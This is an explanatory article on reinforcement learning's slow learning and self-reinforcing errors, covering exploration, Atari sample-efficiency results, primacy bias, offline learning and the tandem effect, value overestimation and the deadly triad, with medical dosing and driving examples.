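# Slow Learning and Self-Reinforcing Errors in Reinforcement Learning, with Cases from Medicine and Autonomous Driving

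## How reinforcement learning learns, and how it can confirm its own mistakes

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns, by trial and reward, how to make a series of decisions. *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (Li, 2022) points out that the feedback scores what the system did without indicating whether it was the correct decision. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) lists applications including games, robotics, autonomous driving, healthcare, and the tuning of large language models after their initial training.

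Reinforcement learning often needs a great deal of experience before it does anything useful. The system's own choices and estimates also shape what it learns next, so more experience can entrench an early error instead of correcting it.

### One patient, one dose an hour

Suppose a doctor in intensive care sets the dose of a blood-pressure drug once an hour. In reinforcement learning (RL), the *state* is the information she has each time she chooses a dose: blood pressure, heart rate, lab results and the doses so far. The *action* is the dose. The *reward* is a number that scores the outcome, say 1 when the patient leaves hospital alive and 0 at every other moment. A *policy* is the rule that turns a state into a dose. The doctor already has a policy, even if she could not write it down, while an RL system typically starts with a bad one and tries to improve it.

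The standard mathematics assumes that the state contains everything from the past that helps predict what happens next, but a hospital chart rarely does. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that when the state is incomplete, the best policy may depend on the whole history of observations and actions, which is usually too much to handle, so designers settle for a summary of it.

The system tries to maximise the *return*, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

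G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. At γ = 0.99, in Murphy's example, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives in 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives in 17, which gives the agent a mild incentive to hurry. If each step is an hourly dose, the same γ reduces a reward of 1 for discharging a patient to 0.18 when discharge is one week away and to about 0.001 when it is four weeks away. The designer has to choose γ, and a value that suits a short game can give almost no weight to a patient's survival a month later.

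A *value estimate* is the learner's prediction of the return from a state, written V(s), or from taking a particular action in a state, written Q(s, a). If treatment has a definite end, γ can be 1. With that γ and the reward above, V(s) is the predicted chance that the patient goes home alive.

### Updating one prediction from another

The learner could wait until the patient goes home or dies and only then correct its predictions. Many RL methods correct them every hour instead:

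V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the state at the start of the hour, s′ is the state an hour later, r is the reward received in between, and α is a small step size. The update adds r to the discounted prediction for s′, then moves the old prediction for s a fraction α of the way toward that sum.

Suppose that at nine o'clock the learner gave the patient a 0.60 chance. By ten, no reward has arrived, but the patient is in a state the learner rates at 0.80. With α = 0.1 and γ = 1, the nine o'clock estimate rises to 0.60 + 0.1 × (0.80 − 0.60) = 0.62.

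The learner made this correction before the patient had gone home or died, using only another prediction. This is called *bootstrapping*. It allows faster updates, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts it with methods that need a complete episode before they can update anything. However, the 0.80 may be wrong. If the true figure was 0.40, the estimate should have dropped to 0.58 instead of rising to 0.62. The next time the learner goes through the same states, it will use the inflated 0.62 to update its estimate for eight o'clock.

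To choose doses, the learner needs Q(s, a), the value of each dose a in each state s. Q-learning, the best-known method for estimating these values, makes the same kind of update but bases its target on the value of the highest-rated dose in the next state, which tends to make its estimates too high.

### Where the experience comes from

A *greedy* learner always takes the action with the highest current estimate. *Exploration* means trying actions whose results are still uncertain to learn about them. *Learning to Play* (2026) compares the learner to a newcomer who has found one route to the supermarket. Every detour takes extra time, but without detours the newcomer will never find a shorter route. The simplest method, ε-greedy, takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate.

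In *online RL*, the learner explores by taking actions and learns from the results as it goes. In *offline RL*, it learns from a fixed record of what others did, such as ten years of intensive care charts, and cannot add to it. The *behaviour policy* is the policy that produced that record, which in this example is the habits of the doctors on duty. Chen and colleagues name two difficulties with such records: they may hardly cover some actions, and the situations they contain differ from those that a new policy would bring about. A simulator is a third source of experience, in which the learner can try any dose in any state any number of times. This removes the problem of exploration, provided that the simulated patient responds like a real one.

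How much experience is enough? *Sample efficiency* is how much performance a learner gains from a given amount of experience. Theorists turn it round and speak of sample complexity, which Chen and colleagues define as the smallest number of samples that guarantees, with high probability, an error below a chosen threshold. Experimenters more often count the steps to a set score. *Effective Reinforcement Learning Control using Conservative Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) did this on four simulated control tasks. On one of them, HalfCheetah, the algorithm that the paper proposes needed 105,000 steps, and PPO, an older and widely used one, needed 950,000. At one decision an hour that is twelve years at a single bedside against 108. (This is a comparison by the new algorithm's own developers, and on another task, Hopper, a rival was faster: 220,000 steps against 325,000.)

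An algorithm can get more from the same experience by learning a model of its environment, in this case how patients respond to doses, and using the model to plan. Chen and colleagues report that, for problems small enough to write out as a table, such model-based methods can reach the theoretical optimum whether the data come from a simulator, online learning or old records. Standard Q-learning falls short of that optimum in some conditions.

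### Two treatments

A simpler problem shows why more experience might fail to correct a mistake. Treatment A succeeds in 60% of patients and treatment B in 70%, but the learner isn't given either figure. It tries each treatment once, then always gives the one with the higher success rate so far, tossing a coin when they tie. Each patient involves one decision and one result, which arrives promptly, so the learner needs no bootstrapping or discounting.

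| First patient on A | First patient on B | Probability | What the learner does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| succeeds | succeeds | 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% | tosses a coin; later results decide |
| succeeds | fails | 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% | gives A to everyone |
| fails | succeeds | 0.4 × 0.7 = 28% | gives B to everyone |
| fails | fails | 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% | tosses a coin until one treatment succeeds, then gives that one to everyone |

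Suppose A succeeds and B fails in their first trials. B's average is now 0. A's average starts at 1 and drifts down towards 0.6, but it can never reach 0 because it includes one success, so B never gets a second trial. After a thousand more patients, all treated with A, the learner has an excellent estimate of A but an estimate of B based on one person, even though every recorded outcome is correct. Treatment has failed for about a hundred more of these patients than it would have with B.

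More than 18% of runs end on A. When treatment fails for both first patients, A is the first to succeed 0.6/1.3 = 46% of the time, which adds 5.5 percentage points. Some runs that begin with two successes also end on A.

*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) gives a version of this as the classic argument for exploration. ("Bandit" is the field's name for such problems, after the slot machine.) Trying each treatment more than once before settling reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. With ten first trials of each, the chance that B fails every time is about six in a million, but the learner also gives up on B if B merely falls behind A and stays behind. In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) proved that when two options are too close for the first trials to separate, the chance that a greedy learner never returns to the better one shrinks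 no faster than one over the square root of the number of first trials, up to a constant factor. A hundred times as many first trials may therefore reduce that chance only tenfold.

Continued exploration does work. With ε at 0.1 and two treatments, random picks assign about 5% of patients to B, or fifty in a thousand, which is usually enough to expose the mistake. But exploration also keeps assigning about 5% of patients to the worse treatment unless somebody lowers ε over time.

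Less wasteful methods focus exploration on the treatments whose results are most uncertain. The upper-confidence-bound method adds a margin to each treatment's average, large for a treatment with few trials and small for one with many, and gives the treatment with the highest total. It therefore soon returns to B, which has had only one trial. Thompson sampling gives each treatment with a probability equal to the probability, based on the data so far, that it is the best. Both methods perform nearly as well as any method can on such problems. However, Banihashem and colleagues show that a small fixed margin leaves a chance of permanent failure that persists no matter how many patients arrive.

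Banihashem and colleagues cite earlier proofs that a greedy learner can still do well when patients differ enough. The treatment that looks best then changes from patient to patient, so the learner tries every treatment anyway. These proofs need strong assumptions about how a patient's features relate to the result.

### Four places where an error can feed itself

The learner didn't correct its mistake about B because it had underestimated B. If it had overestimated B, it would have given B, seen the failures and lowered its estimate. *DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) calls this process corrective feedback. It can fail at several points, and a fix for one may not help with the others.

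- **The learner's own estimates.** With bootstrapping, a wrong value for one state becomes the target for the states that lead to it. In small simulated problems Kumar and colleagues found that extra visits to a state could go together with a growing error there, because the fault lay in another state that the learner seldom visited.
- **The data that its choices produce.** This is the fate of treatment B: the learner avoids an option and so collects nothing that could change its estimate.
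- **A test with the same flaws as the training data.** Suppose that doctors gave the highest doses to the sickest patients and the charts don't record how sick they were. A policy that learns from those charts may wrongly treat high doses as deadly, and a simulator that rests on the same charts will mark it correct.
- **A deployed system that changes its successor's training records.** An alarm goes off, the doctor steps in, the patient recovers, and the chart now pairs the danger signs with a good outcome. The next model can learn from such charts that the signs are harmless.

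The last two can also occur without RL, in any model trained on records and then tested or retrained on records.

### Why medicine and driving are hard settings

Exploration is the way out of the two-treatment trap, but in a hospital or on a road it can injure people. With ε = 0.1, a system that sets a dose every hour would pick one at random about every ten hours. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, contrast this with a system that learned the racing game Gran Turismo well enough to beat champion human players. It could explore extensively because a crash in the simulator hurt nobody, and the game's rules and physics stayed much the same afterwards.

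When a system deals with people, exploration may harm them, burden them or make them quit, and both the people and the technology change between deployments. Gazi and colleagues warn that a method with a mathematically proven limit on its total long-run losses can still perform very badly for the first patients, when it has little data.

Developers rely on old records and simulators. Old records provide little evidence about doses that no doctor gave. Developers must also judge the new policy from data that the old policy produced, a problem called off-policy evaluation.

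Outcomes also come late. If the reward is survival at 28 days, an hourly dosing policy makes 672 decisions and receives a single reward, which doesn't show which doses helped. Gazi and colleagues describe a common workaround, which is to reward an earlier result that has a causal link to the final outcome. This speeds up learning, but the system then optimises the earlier result, so the policy's quality depends heavily on whether the assumed causal link is correct.

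A learner can also miss a danger because it is rare. If a dose triggers a fatal reaction once in 10,000 uses, a record of 10,000 uses has a 37% chance of containing no such reaction, and it takes about 30,000 uses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The same arithmetic applies to a manoeuvre that causes a serious crash once in 10,000 attempts. A learner with no example of the event will rate the dose or the manoeuvre as if the danger did not exist, and a test that draws on the same 10,000 cases can't reveal the mistake because it has no example either.

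## Atari games and the cost of learning from nothing

Much of what researchers know about how slowly RL learns comes from experiments with home video games of the late 1970s and 1980s. In 2015 Mnih and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* that one program, the Deep Q-Network (DQN), had learned to play dozens of Atari 2600 games from the screen's pixels and the score. It started learning each game with no information about the rules or even which coloured shape the joystick moved.

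DQN is Q-learning with a neural network in place of a table. The network takes in the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and outputs a value estimate for every joystick action. Exploration is ε-greedy. The network trains on random samples from a replay memory of the last million frames, so one moment of play can be used in many updates. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that DQN did far worse without the replay memory. The update targets come from a second copy of the network, which stays frozen for a while so that the targets don't shift with every update.

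DQN played each game for 200 million frames. At 60 frames a second, that is 926 hours, or almost 39 days without a break. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) reports that the professional tester who set the human scores had about two hours of practice.

Researchers put different games on one scale by setting random play at 0% and the human tester at 100%. In Breakout, for example, random play scores 1.7 and the human 30.5, according to the reference list in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026). An agent that scores 290 at Breakout rates about 1,000%, and a few such scores can greatly raise the mean. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, report a mean of 220% for DQN but a median of 96%.

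At Montezuma's Revenge DQN got nowhere. *Nature DQN*, an unsigned set of notes on the 2015 paper, records its score there as zero.

### Why the start is slow

In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb down ladders, cross a rope and get past a rolling skull to reach a key, which earns the first points. Most mistakes on the way lose the player a life. Someone who has never played the game can see the key and a locked door and probably guess that the key opens the door. DQN has only the score to learn from, and the score stays at zero until it reaches the key.

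A simpler task shows how rare rewards can be when a player acts at random. Suppose the player must make 20 choices between left and right. One wrong choice ends the attempt, and the player earns a reward only by getting all 20 right. Random play succeeds on average once in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, attempts, and each additional choice doubles that number. After a million attempts, there is still a 39% chance that the player has never succeeded.

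An ordinary Q-learner learns nothing from the failures. A wrong choice leads to a reward of 0, so its estimate is 0, but the estimates for the right choices are also 0 because no attempt has yet reached the end. With all the estimates equal, the greedy part of ε-greedy has no basis for preferring one choice over another, and the learner plays at random however many failures it has stored.

Giving a point for every correct choice makes the task almost trivial. The learner picks a side at random at each new choice, fails there once on average, and afterwards prefers the side that earned the point. It needs about 20 failed attempts instead of a million.

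Random exploration also has no tendency to return to the edge of what the learner has already reached. A common remedy is a novelty bonus, an extra reward for entering states that the learner has rarely or never seen. In the 20-choice task, this works much like giving a point for each correct choice. Whitney (2021), in *Techniques for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, credits such bonuses with eventually solving Montezuma's Revenge.

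A learner without directed exploration may also settle too soon. Whitney built a small world with a reward of 0.1 near the starting point and a reward of 1.0 further away. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for control tasks, found the small reward but never got far enough to find the large one. As in the two-treatment example, the learner missed the better option, here because of distance rather than bad luck. When Whitney added a separate policy for exploration, the learner found the small reward and then moved on to the large one. But in a grid-world test, an ordinary novelty bonus kept the learner wandering after it had enough data to go straight to the goal. Whitney also constructed a case in which his own method fails, with a tiny goal close to the start that random actions find more easily than a systematic search does.

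Even after the first success, the learner has to work out which actions led to it, which is called the *credit assignment* problem. In Ye and colleagues' Pong example, a player who doesn't move will miss the ball, but loses the point many frames after moving would have helped.

Suppose a learner in the 20-choice task updates its estimate for each choice as it goes, using the estimate for the next choice, and tosses a coin when two estimates tie. The first success raises only the estimate for choice 20. To raise the estimate for choice 19, the learner must reach choice 20 again, which takes another 2¹⁹ attempts on average because the first 19 choices are still coin tosses. Raising the estimate for choice 18 then takes 2¹⁸ attempts, and so on back to the first choice. The total is about 2.1 million attempts, half of them after the first success. A learner with a replay memory can instead learn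 the whole sequence by replaying its one success 20 times. This avoids the million or so attempts after the first success, but the learner still needs about a million to reach it.

Noise slows learning further. DQN chooses an action 15 times a second, and a single press of the joystick rarely changes the outcome much, so the available actions have similar values, while the results vary widely. Suppose two actions are worth 10.0 and 10.2 points on average, and individual results have a standard deviation of 5. The learner needs about 5,000 independent trials of each action before the difference is twice its standard error. Bootstrapping reduces the variation because it uses a value estimate that averages over many futures, but early in training that estimate is mostly wrong.

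A compromise is to add up the real rewards over several steps and use an estimate only for what comes after. With ten steps, credit in the 20-choice task moves back ten choices at a time. But the targets become noisier and include the results of any poor actions the learner took in those steps.

Whitney cites proofs that, in the worst case, the experience an RL algorithm needs grows exponentially with the number of steps in the task. Since algorithms solve long, realistic tasks with far less experience, he infers that such tasks have considerable structure that makes them easier. The 20-choice task has no such structure. Structure also helps only if the algorithm can exploit it, and DQN roughly can't when a game involves a key and a door.

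### Two hours of play

Other researchers tried to cut the 39 days. Kaiser and colleagues proposed a benchmark, now called Atari 100k, which allows an agent 100,000 actions per game. Each action lasts four frames, so the limit is 1.85 hours of play, close to the human tester's practice time. The benchmark's 26 games do not include Montezuma's Revenge. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) describes them as games that need neither advanced exploration nor memory. Better results on Atari 100k therefore show progress on noise, credit assignment and the use of data, but are little evidence of progress on finding rare rewards.

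The first method, SimPLe, learned a model of each game, a network that predicts the next picture from the recent ones and the joystick action. The policy could then practise inside the model, which used computation but no real frames. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019) reports that SimPLe learned faster than Rainbow (an improved DQN) and PPO, two leading algorithms without such a model, on nearly all the games. On a few, it needed less than a tenth of their experience. Its median score was only 14.4% of human level.

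Critics soon questioned whether SimPLe's model explained its results. Ye and colleagues cite two replies to SimPLe which found that Rainbow did about as well once its settings were adjusted for a small amount of data. One likely reason is that a replay memory is already a crude model of the game. It can't show what would have happened after a different action, but the learner can reuse its accurate record of what did happen as often as needed.

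Ye and colleagues made a much stronger case for learned models in 2021 with EfficientZero. It builds on MuZero, a DeepMind system that learns to predict rewards and values and uses those predictions to search through possible sequences of actions before it picks one. With only two hours of play MuZero did poorly, and Ye and colleagues made three changes:

- MuZero's model learned only from rewards, values and the results of its own search, which are thin or noisy signals. EfficientZero also compares the state it predicted with the state it then observed, which gives it hundreds of numbers to learn from at every step.
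- Instead of predicting the exact frame in which a point will be won or lost, it predicts the total reward over the next several steps. In Pong that is far easier.
- Old records contain the actions of an earlier, worse policy. EfficientZero uses its model to recalculate what those positions are worth under the current one.

EfficientZero reached a mean of 194.3% of human performance and a median of 109.0%, with 500 times less play than DQN. (These figures are from the paper's abstract; the results section has 190.4% and 116.0%.) Ye and colleagues called it the first algorithm to beat human performance on Atari with so little data. Schwarzer and colleagues point out that it also needed about 512 processor cores and four graphics chips for 8.5 hours.

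### The price of reusing experience

A simpler way to get more from two hours of play is to train on the same records more often. The *replay ratio* is the number of updates per action. DQN's was 0.25, or one update for every four actions. Raising the ratio requires no new experience, but past a certain point it makes agents perform worse.

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested an extreme case of this on a simulated four-legged robot. They let an SAC agent collect 100 data points, updated it 100,000 times on those alone, and then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million new data points. An otherwise identical agent without the heavy early training learned to run.

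No one would train an agent that way in practice, so their second experiment matters more. They ran SAC with nine updates per step, which is high but not unreasonable, and it performed badly. Then they gave the failed agent's records to an untrained agent with the same settings as its starting memory. The untrained agent improved quickly and came close to the best possible score. The failed agent therefore had adequate data but could no longer learn from it.

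Nikishin and colleagues call this *primacy bias*, a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning. More data would have exposed the mistake about treatment B, but it did not help here because the fault was in the network. The two problems can make each other worse, since an agent that plays badly also collects worse data. In one task with rare rewards, an agent made no progress even though about 2% of the attempts in its memory had reached the goal. Its score alone would have made this look like a failure to explore.

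The remedy is to reset part of the network to random values at regular intervals while keeping the replay memory. Performance drops sharply after each reset and then recovers, often within a few thousand steps, because the new layers can learn from everything in the memory at once. Emptying the memory as well severely hurt performance.

On Atari 100k, resetting only the last layer of an agent called SPR raised its score from 38.0% to 47.8%. On simulated control tasks, resets raised scores by 31% for SAC, although its error ranges overlap, and by 34% for DrQ, which learns from images. The gains grew with the replay ratio, and at 32 updates per step, resets more than doubled SAC's performance. On an easy running task, resets made no real difference.

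Nikishin and colleagues offer no theory for how often to reset or how much of the network to wipe, so someone still has to decide both. They also acknowledge that the temporary collapse after a reset may be unacceptable where performance during learning matters. They suggest training the fresh layers on stored data before the agent acts again, or mixing the new network's actions with the old one's for a while.

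### Larger networks and the scores since 2023

Resets made it possible to combine heavy reuse with a large network. Schwarzer and colleagues did this in 2023 with an agent called BBF, for "Bigger, Better, Faster". It has no model to search through. Its network has 15 layers, each four times the usual width, and it makes eight updates per action, 32 times DQN's rate. A larger network alone made an earlier agent worse, and BBF depends on several other changes:

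- Resets are harsher than in the agent it builds on.
- After each reset, BBF counts ten steps of real reward before it relies on an estimate, and gradually reduces this to three. Credit travels fast at first, and the estimates become more accurate later.
- The discount factor rises from 0.97 to 0.997 over the same period. A reward 100 actions away, or about seven seconds of play, counts for 5% of its value at the start and 74% at the end.
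- BBF also learns to predict its own later internal states, much as EfficientZero does. Performance fell substantially without this.

Schwarzer and colleagues use the interquartile mean (IQM), the average of the middle half of all runs, which a few games with very high scores can't inflate. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) lists an IQM of 104.5% for BBF, with a mean of 224.7% and a median of 91.7%. BBF has a higher mean than EfficientZero but a lower median. It also needed much less computation, running for ten hours on half of one graphics chip. Results described as "human level" still vary widely between games, and in 2023 no agent reached the human score on all 26 games from two hours of play.

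Schwarzer and colleagues worried that years of work on the same 26 games had produced methods that suited only those games. They tested BBF on 29 other Atari games and made the controls less reliable by repeating the previous action a quarter of the time. The new games were much harder, but BBF still roughly matched DQN on them with 1/500 of the data, as it did on the original 26. This is good evidence that the methods carry over to other Atari games.

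Since then the gains have been smaller and harder to rank. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) named *EfficientZero V2* (2024) as the state of the art, so search with a learned model still led in mid-2025. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning*, from August 2026, claims the best median and interquartile mean among the methods it compares. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) aims for a different kind of efficiency by using one model for all the games. It scored 110.4%, compared with 114.2% for an earlier method, STORM, in the same researchers' tests.

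Feigenbaum and colleagues tried to reduce noise with MeanQ-BBF, an agent that trains five copies of BBF and averages their estimates. At two updates per action, its IQM was 96%, against 84% for a single BBF. A single network about as large as the five combined scored only 72%, so the gain came from the averaging rather than the extra size. MeanQ-BBF needed eight times as much computing as BBF. To save computing, they ran both agents at fewer than the eight updates per action that BBF prefers, which is why their 2026 result of 96% is lower than BBF's own result from 2023.

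Some methods also still use large training budgets. Agent57 has passed human level on all 57 games of the wider Atari collection, according to *Playing Atari Space Invaders with Sparse Cosine Optimized Policy Evolution* (2025), but *GDI* (2021) reports that it needed tens of years of play. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) still trains for 200 million frames on each of a set of harder games, the same budget as DQN. *Learning to Play* still describes credit assignment over long periods as hard.

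### Without a cheap, exact simulator

The two hours in these results refer to the play in a single training run. Feigenbaum and colleagues compared three agents on 26 games, with five runs per agent on each game, for a total of 390 runs and about 720 hours of play. They also took most of their settings from earlier researchers who had done many runs of their own. Repeated runs of a game require only computing, but a hospital can't train 390 dosing systems from scratch on patients to find out which settings work.

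In games, agents are tested in the same simulator they trained in. Whitney argues that the most impressive results in deep RL all relied on simulators, and that this drew researchers towards problems that are easy to simulate and away from learning with little data. Simulators of fluids, soft materials or many touching objects can run slower than real time, and somebody has to make sure they keep matching the real system. *Physical Atari* (2026) instead offers a platform for real-time RL on robots.

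Reusing data, watching for overfitting to early experience, and predicting more than the reward probably help outside games too. Resets helped in simulated robots as well as in games. Game scores are a poor guide for medicine, because researchers mostly judge an agent by how it plays after training. Lives lost during training and collapses in performance after a reset don't count against it, though similar failures would matter when treating patients.

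The amount of data is also misleading, because rewards can be much rarer in medicine than in Atari games. The hourly dosing system would reach the 100,000 steps allowed by Atari 100k after treating 149 patients for 28 days, and many hospitals could supply that many patients. But with survival as the only reward, it would receive one reward per patient, or 149 in total, while Breakout gives a reward every time the ball hits a brick.

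## Learners that cannot test their own guesses

A hospital that can't let a dosing system experiment on patients can still train it on their medical records. DQN makes this look feasible because it also learns from stored records, many of them generated by older versions of its policy. But DQN's records come from its own play. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) tested how much that matters by training two agents on exactly the same data while letting only one choose the actions.

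### Two agents, one stream of data

The design follows a 1963 experiment by Held and Hein, who coupled the movements of two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one could steer. Only the animal that steered developed adequate vision.

In the Atari version, the *active* agent plays a game and learns from its own play. The *passive* agent has the same kind of network with different random starting weights, and it trains on the same batches of the active agent's records in the same order. Training lasts 200 rounds of a million steps each. After each round, the researchers measure both agents' skill by having them play the game, but the passive agent learns nothing from its own play.

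The passive agent generally does much worse than the active agent, even though the same data are good enough to teach the active agent. Ostrovski and colleagues call this gap the *tandem effect* and found it across 57 Atari games, as well as with other agents and on simpler tasks. Halfway through training, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average. Their value estimates were similar for the actions that the active agent usually took and less closely related for the rest. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive agent's value estimates for some actions were far too high and kept rising.

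Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, had already seen this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with an algorithm called DDPG. They tried three sets of records, each a million steps long. The first held everything another DDPG agent did while it learned, with a lot of random noise added to its actions for variety. The second came from one of two agents that both learned from those records side by side. The third came from a fully trained agent that served as an expert.

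Each time, the agent that had only the records did significantly worse than the agent that produced them. Even with the expert's records, the learner soon began to prefer actions the expert would not have taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task.

Fujimoto and colleagues call the cause *extrapolation error*, an unrealistic value for an action that rarely or never appears in the data for a given state. A neural network outputs a value for every action, and it bases the values of untried actions on what it has learned about other actions and states.

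### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose a state has ten actions, all with a true value of 0, and each of the learner's estimates is off by independent, normally distributed noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The estimates are right on average, but Q-learning uses the highest of the ten, which averages 1.54.

The highest estimate can be too high even when the errors are not independent. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved that if the value estimates for m equally good actions are right on average but have a mean squared error of C, the highest is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). For ten actions and a mean squared error of 1, that minimum is a third of a point.

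Bootstrapping passes the excess to earlier states. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no rewards, the state one step back gets a target of 0.99 × 1.54 = 1.52 instead of 0. If it also has ten equally good actions and the same amount of noise, its highest estimate averages 1.52 + 1.54 = 3.06, so the state before it gets a target of 3.03. If the noise persists at every update, the bias b stops growing when

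b = 0.99 × (b + 1.54)

which gives b ≈ 152, in a world where no action earns anything.

This is an extreme case, since noise usually shrinks as data accumulate. A bias that is equal for all actions also does no harm, because it leaves their ranking unchanged, but in practice the bias differs between actions. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that DQN overestimated its values in all 49 Atari games they tested. In two of them, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its scores fell as the estimates rose sharply, but in Pong it played optimally despite slight overestimation. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites a 1993 result by Thrun and Schwartz that if learning inflates the values by γc, Q-learning fails to find the best policy once γ exceeds 1/(1 + c). At γ = 0.99, this happens once c exceeds about 0.01, so a learner that gives weight to distant rewards can tolerate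 very little bias.

An online learner tends to discover an overestimate by acting on it. Suppose doctors gave only low doses, with a 0.60 chance of survival, and medium doses, with a 0.70 chance. A network may continue the trend and predict 0.80 for a high dose, when the true chance is 0.30. An online learner would give the high dose and lower its estimate after patients died. An offline learner has no record of a high dose, so it has no data to correct the 0.80. Bootstrapping then spreads the error to its estimates for earlier hours.

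In the two-treatment example, the lasting error was an underestimate. Offline, estimates of untried actions can stay too high or too low, but overestimates do more damage because they lead the learner to choose those actions.

### What causes the tandem effect

Ostrovski and colleagues concluded that bootstrapping makes the passive agent's problem worse but does not cause it. They tested this by training both networks towards the active agent's targets. The passive agent's values were then no higher than the active agent's, but it still failed to learn effectively in all but the easiest games.

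In a second test, called the forked tandem, they trained one agent normally and then copied its network. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy trained on that play. The copy began as a good player and had an endless supply of data from the policy it started with, but its performance decayed rapidly in all but the easiest games. It collapsed even when it was trained only to predict the returns that followed each recorded action, without bootstrapping or taking a maximum over actions.

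Those predictions were accurate for the recorded play, and the errors were in actions that the original seldom took. An agent also takes the maximum over its estimates when it picks its next move, so one overestimated action is enough to make it play badly in that state, even if its other estimates are accurate.

The other tests point to the data and the network together:

- More random actions by the active agent narrowed the relative gap. Randomness in the game's controls made no substantial difference, presumably because it doesn't add new choices to the records.
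- A larger replay memory mostly delayed the passive agent's decline. Extra updates on the same records made it worse, much as they do in primacy bias, so the cause was not too little training.
- On small control tasks, wider networks had a smaller gap and deeper ones a larger gap. In the Atari games, a passive agent that borrowed all but the last layer of the active agent's network did as well as the active agent.

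Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that deep RL is unstable on "(almost) any fixed data distribution", but their evidence comes mostly from one family of algorithms in games. They also cite an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues where offline learning worked well on Atari. That dataset had all 200 million steps of a training run, while the tandem agents' memory held one million, and Ostrovski and colleagues suspect that this difference explains the outcomes. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports a result that fits this view. Standard methods trained on Atari records from a single policy did worse than both online DQN and the policy itself. Charts from a hospital where every doctor follows one protocol would resemble that single-policy data, so disagreement among doctors is probably useful to an offline learner.

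Finally, Ostrovski and colleagues let the passive agent learn from some of its own play. When 10% to 20% of each training batch came from its own games, the gap shrank substantially, and when half did, it disappeared. The agent played throughout training to fill its own memory, so the result doesn't show that a tenth of the usual experience would be enough.

### When values grow without limit

The estimates in the ten-action example level off at 152, but under some conditions a learner's estimates never do. Sutton and Barto named the combination that can cause this the *deadly triad*: bootstrapping, off-policy data (data from a policy other than the one the learner is evaluating), and function approximation. Function approximation means computing values from shared parameters, as a neural network does, instead of storing each one separately.

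Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, explain it with two states and a single adjustable weight w. The first state has value w, the second has value 2w, and the first leads to the second. All rewards are 0, so the correct w is 0. If the learner updates only the first state, each update changes w in proportion to

γ × 2w − w = (2γ − 1)w

When γ is above ½, this pushes w away from 0. With γ = 0.99, a step size of 0.1 and a starting value of 1, w is 1.098 after one update and about 107 after fifty. Each update moves the first state's value towards its target, but the target depends on the same weight, so it moves nearly twice as far in the same direction.

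Removing any one of the three ingredients solves the problem. If the learner used real returns, its target would be 0. If it stored the two values in a table, raising one would leave the other unchanged. If it followed its own policy, it would update the second state often enough to bring w back down. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a well-known six-state example that Baird published in 1995, and notes that any two of the ingredients are safe together.

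DQN combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning, and still works. To find out why, van Hasselt and colleagues ran 336 variants of it on 57 Atari games. Because they limited rewards and used a discount factor of 0.99, no true value could exceed 100. With plain Q-learning targets, estimates passed 100 in 61% of runs. Estimates often exceeded a million, but typically came back down and never grew without limit. A separate, slowly updated target network made this overestimation much rarer, while larger networks made it more common. All these agents kept collecting their own data, so the results are weak evidence that an offline learner would recover in the same way.

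The tandem collapse also happens without bootstrapping, so it is a separate problem. A method that keeps the values bounded may still leave an offline learner with a bad policy.

### Four remedies and what they cost

*Double Q-learning* keeps two sets of estimates, Q and Q′. One picks the action and the other supplies its value:

target = r + γ Q′(s′, argmaxₐ Q(s′, a))

The argmax is the action with the highest estimate. In the ten-action example, the learner still uses Q to choose the action, so it gets the one whose estimate has the highest error. If the errors in Q′ are independent of those in Q, the value that Q′ gives this action averages 0, and the bias disappears. Double DQN, which van Hasselt and colleagues built in 2015, uses DQN's frozen copy as Q′, so it needs no extra network. It raised the median score on 49 games from 93.5% of human level to 114.7%.

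However, the frozen copy is an older version of the same network, so the two share many errors, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes Double DQN as only a partial fix. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) shows that approximation errors can also create several approximate solutions that double Q-learning could settle on. *The Mean-Squared Error of Double Q-Learning* (2020) found that double Q-learning learned much more slowly at first than Q-learning with the same step size, but doubling the step size and averaging the two sets of estimates more than made up for this.

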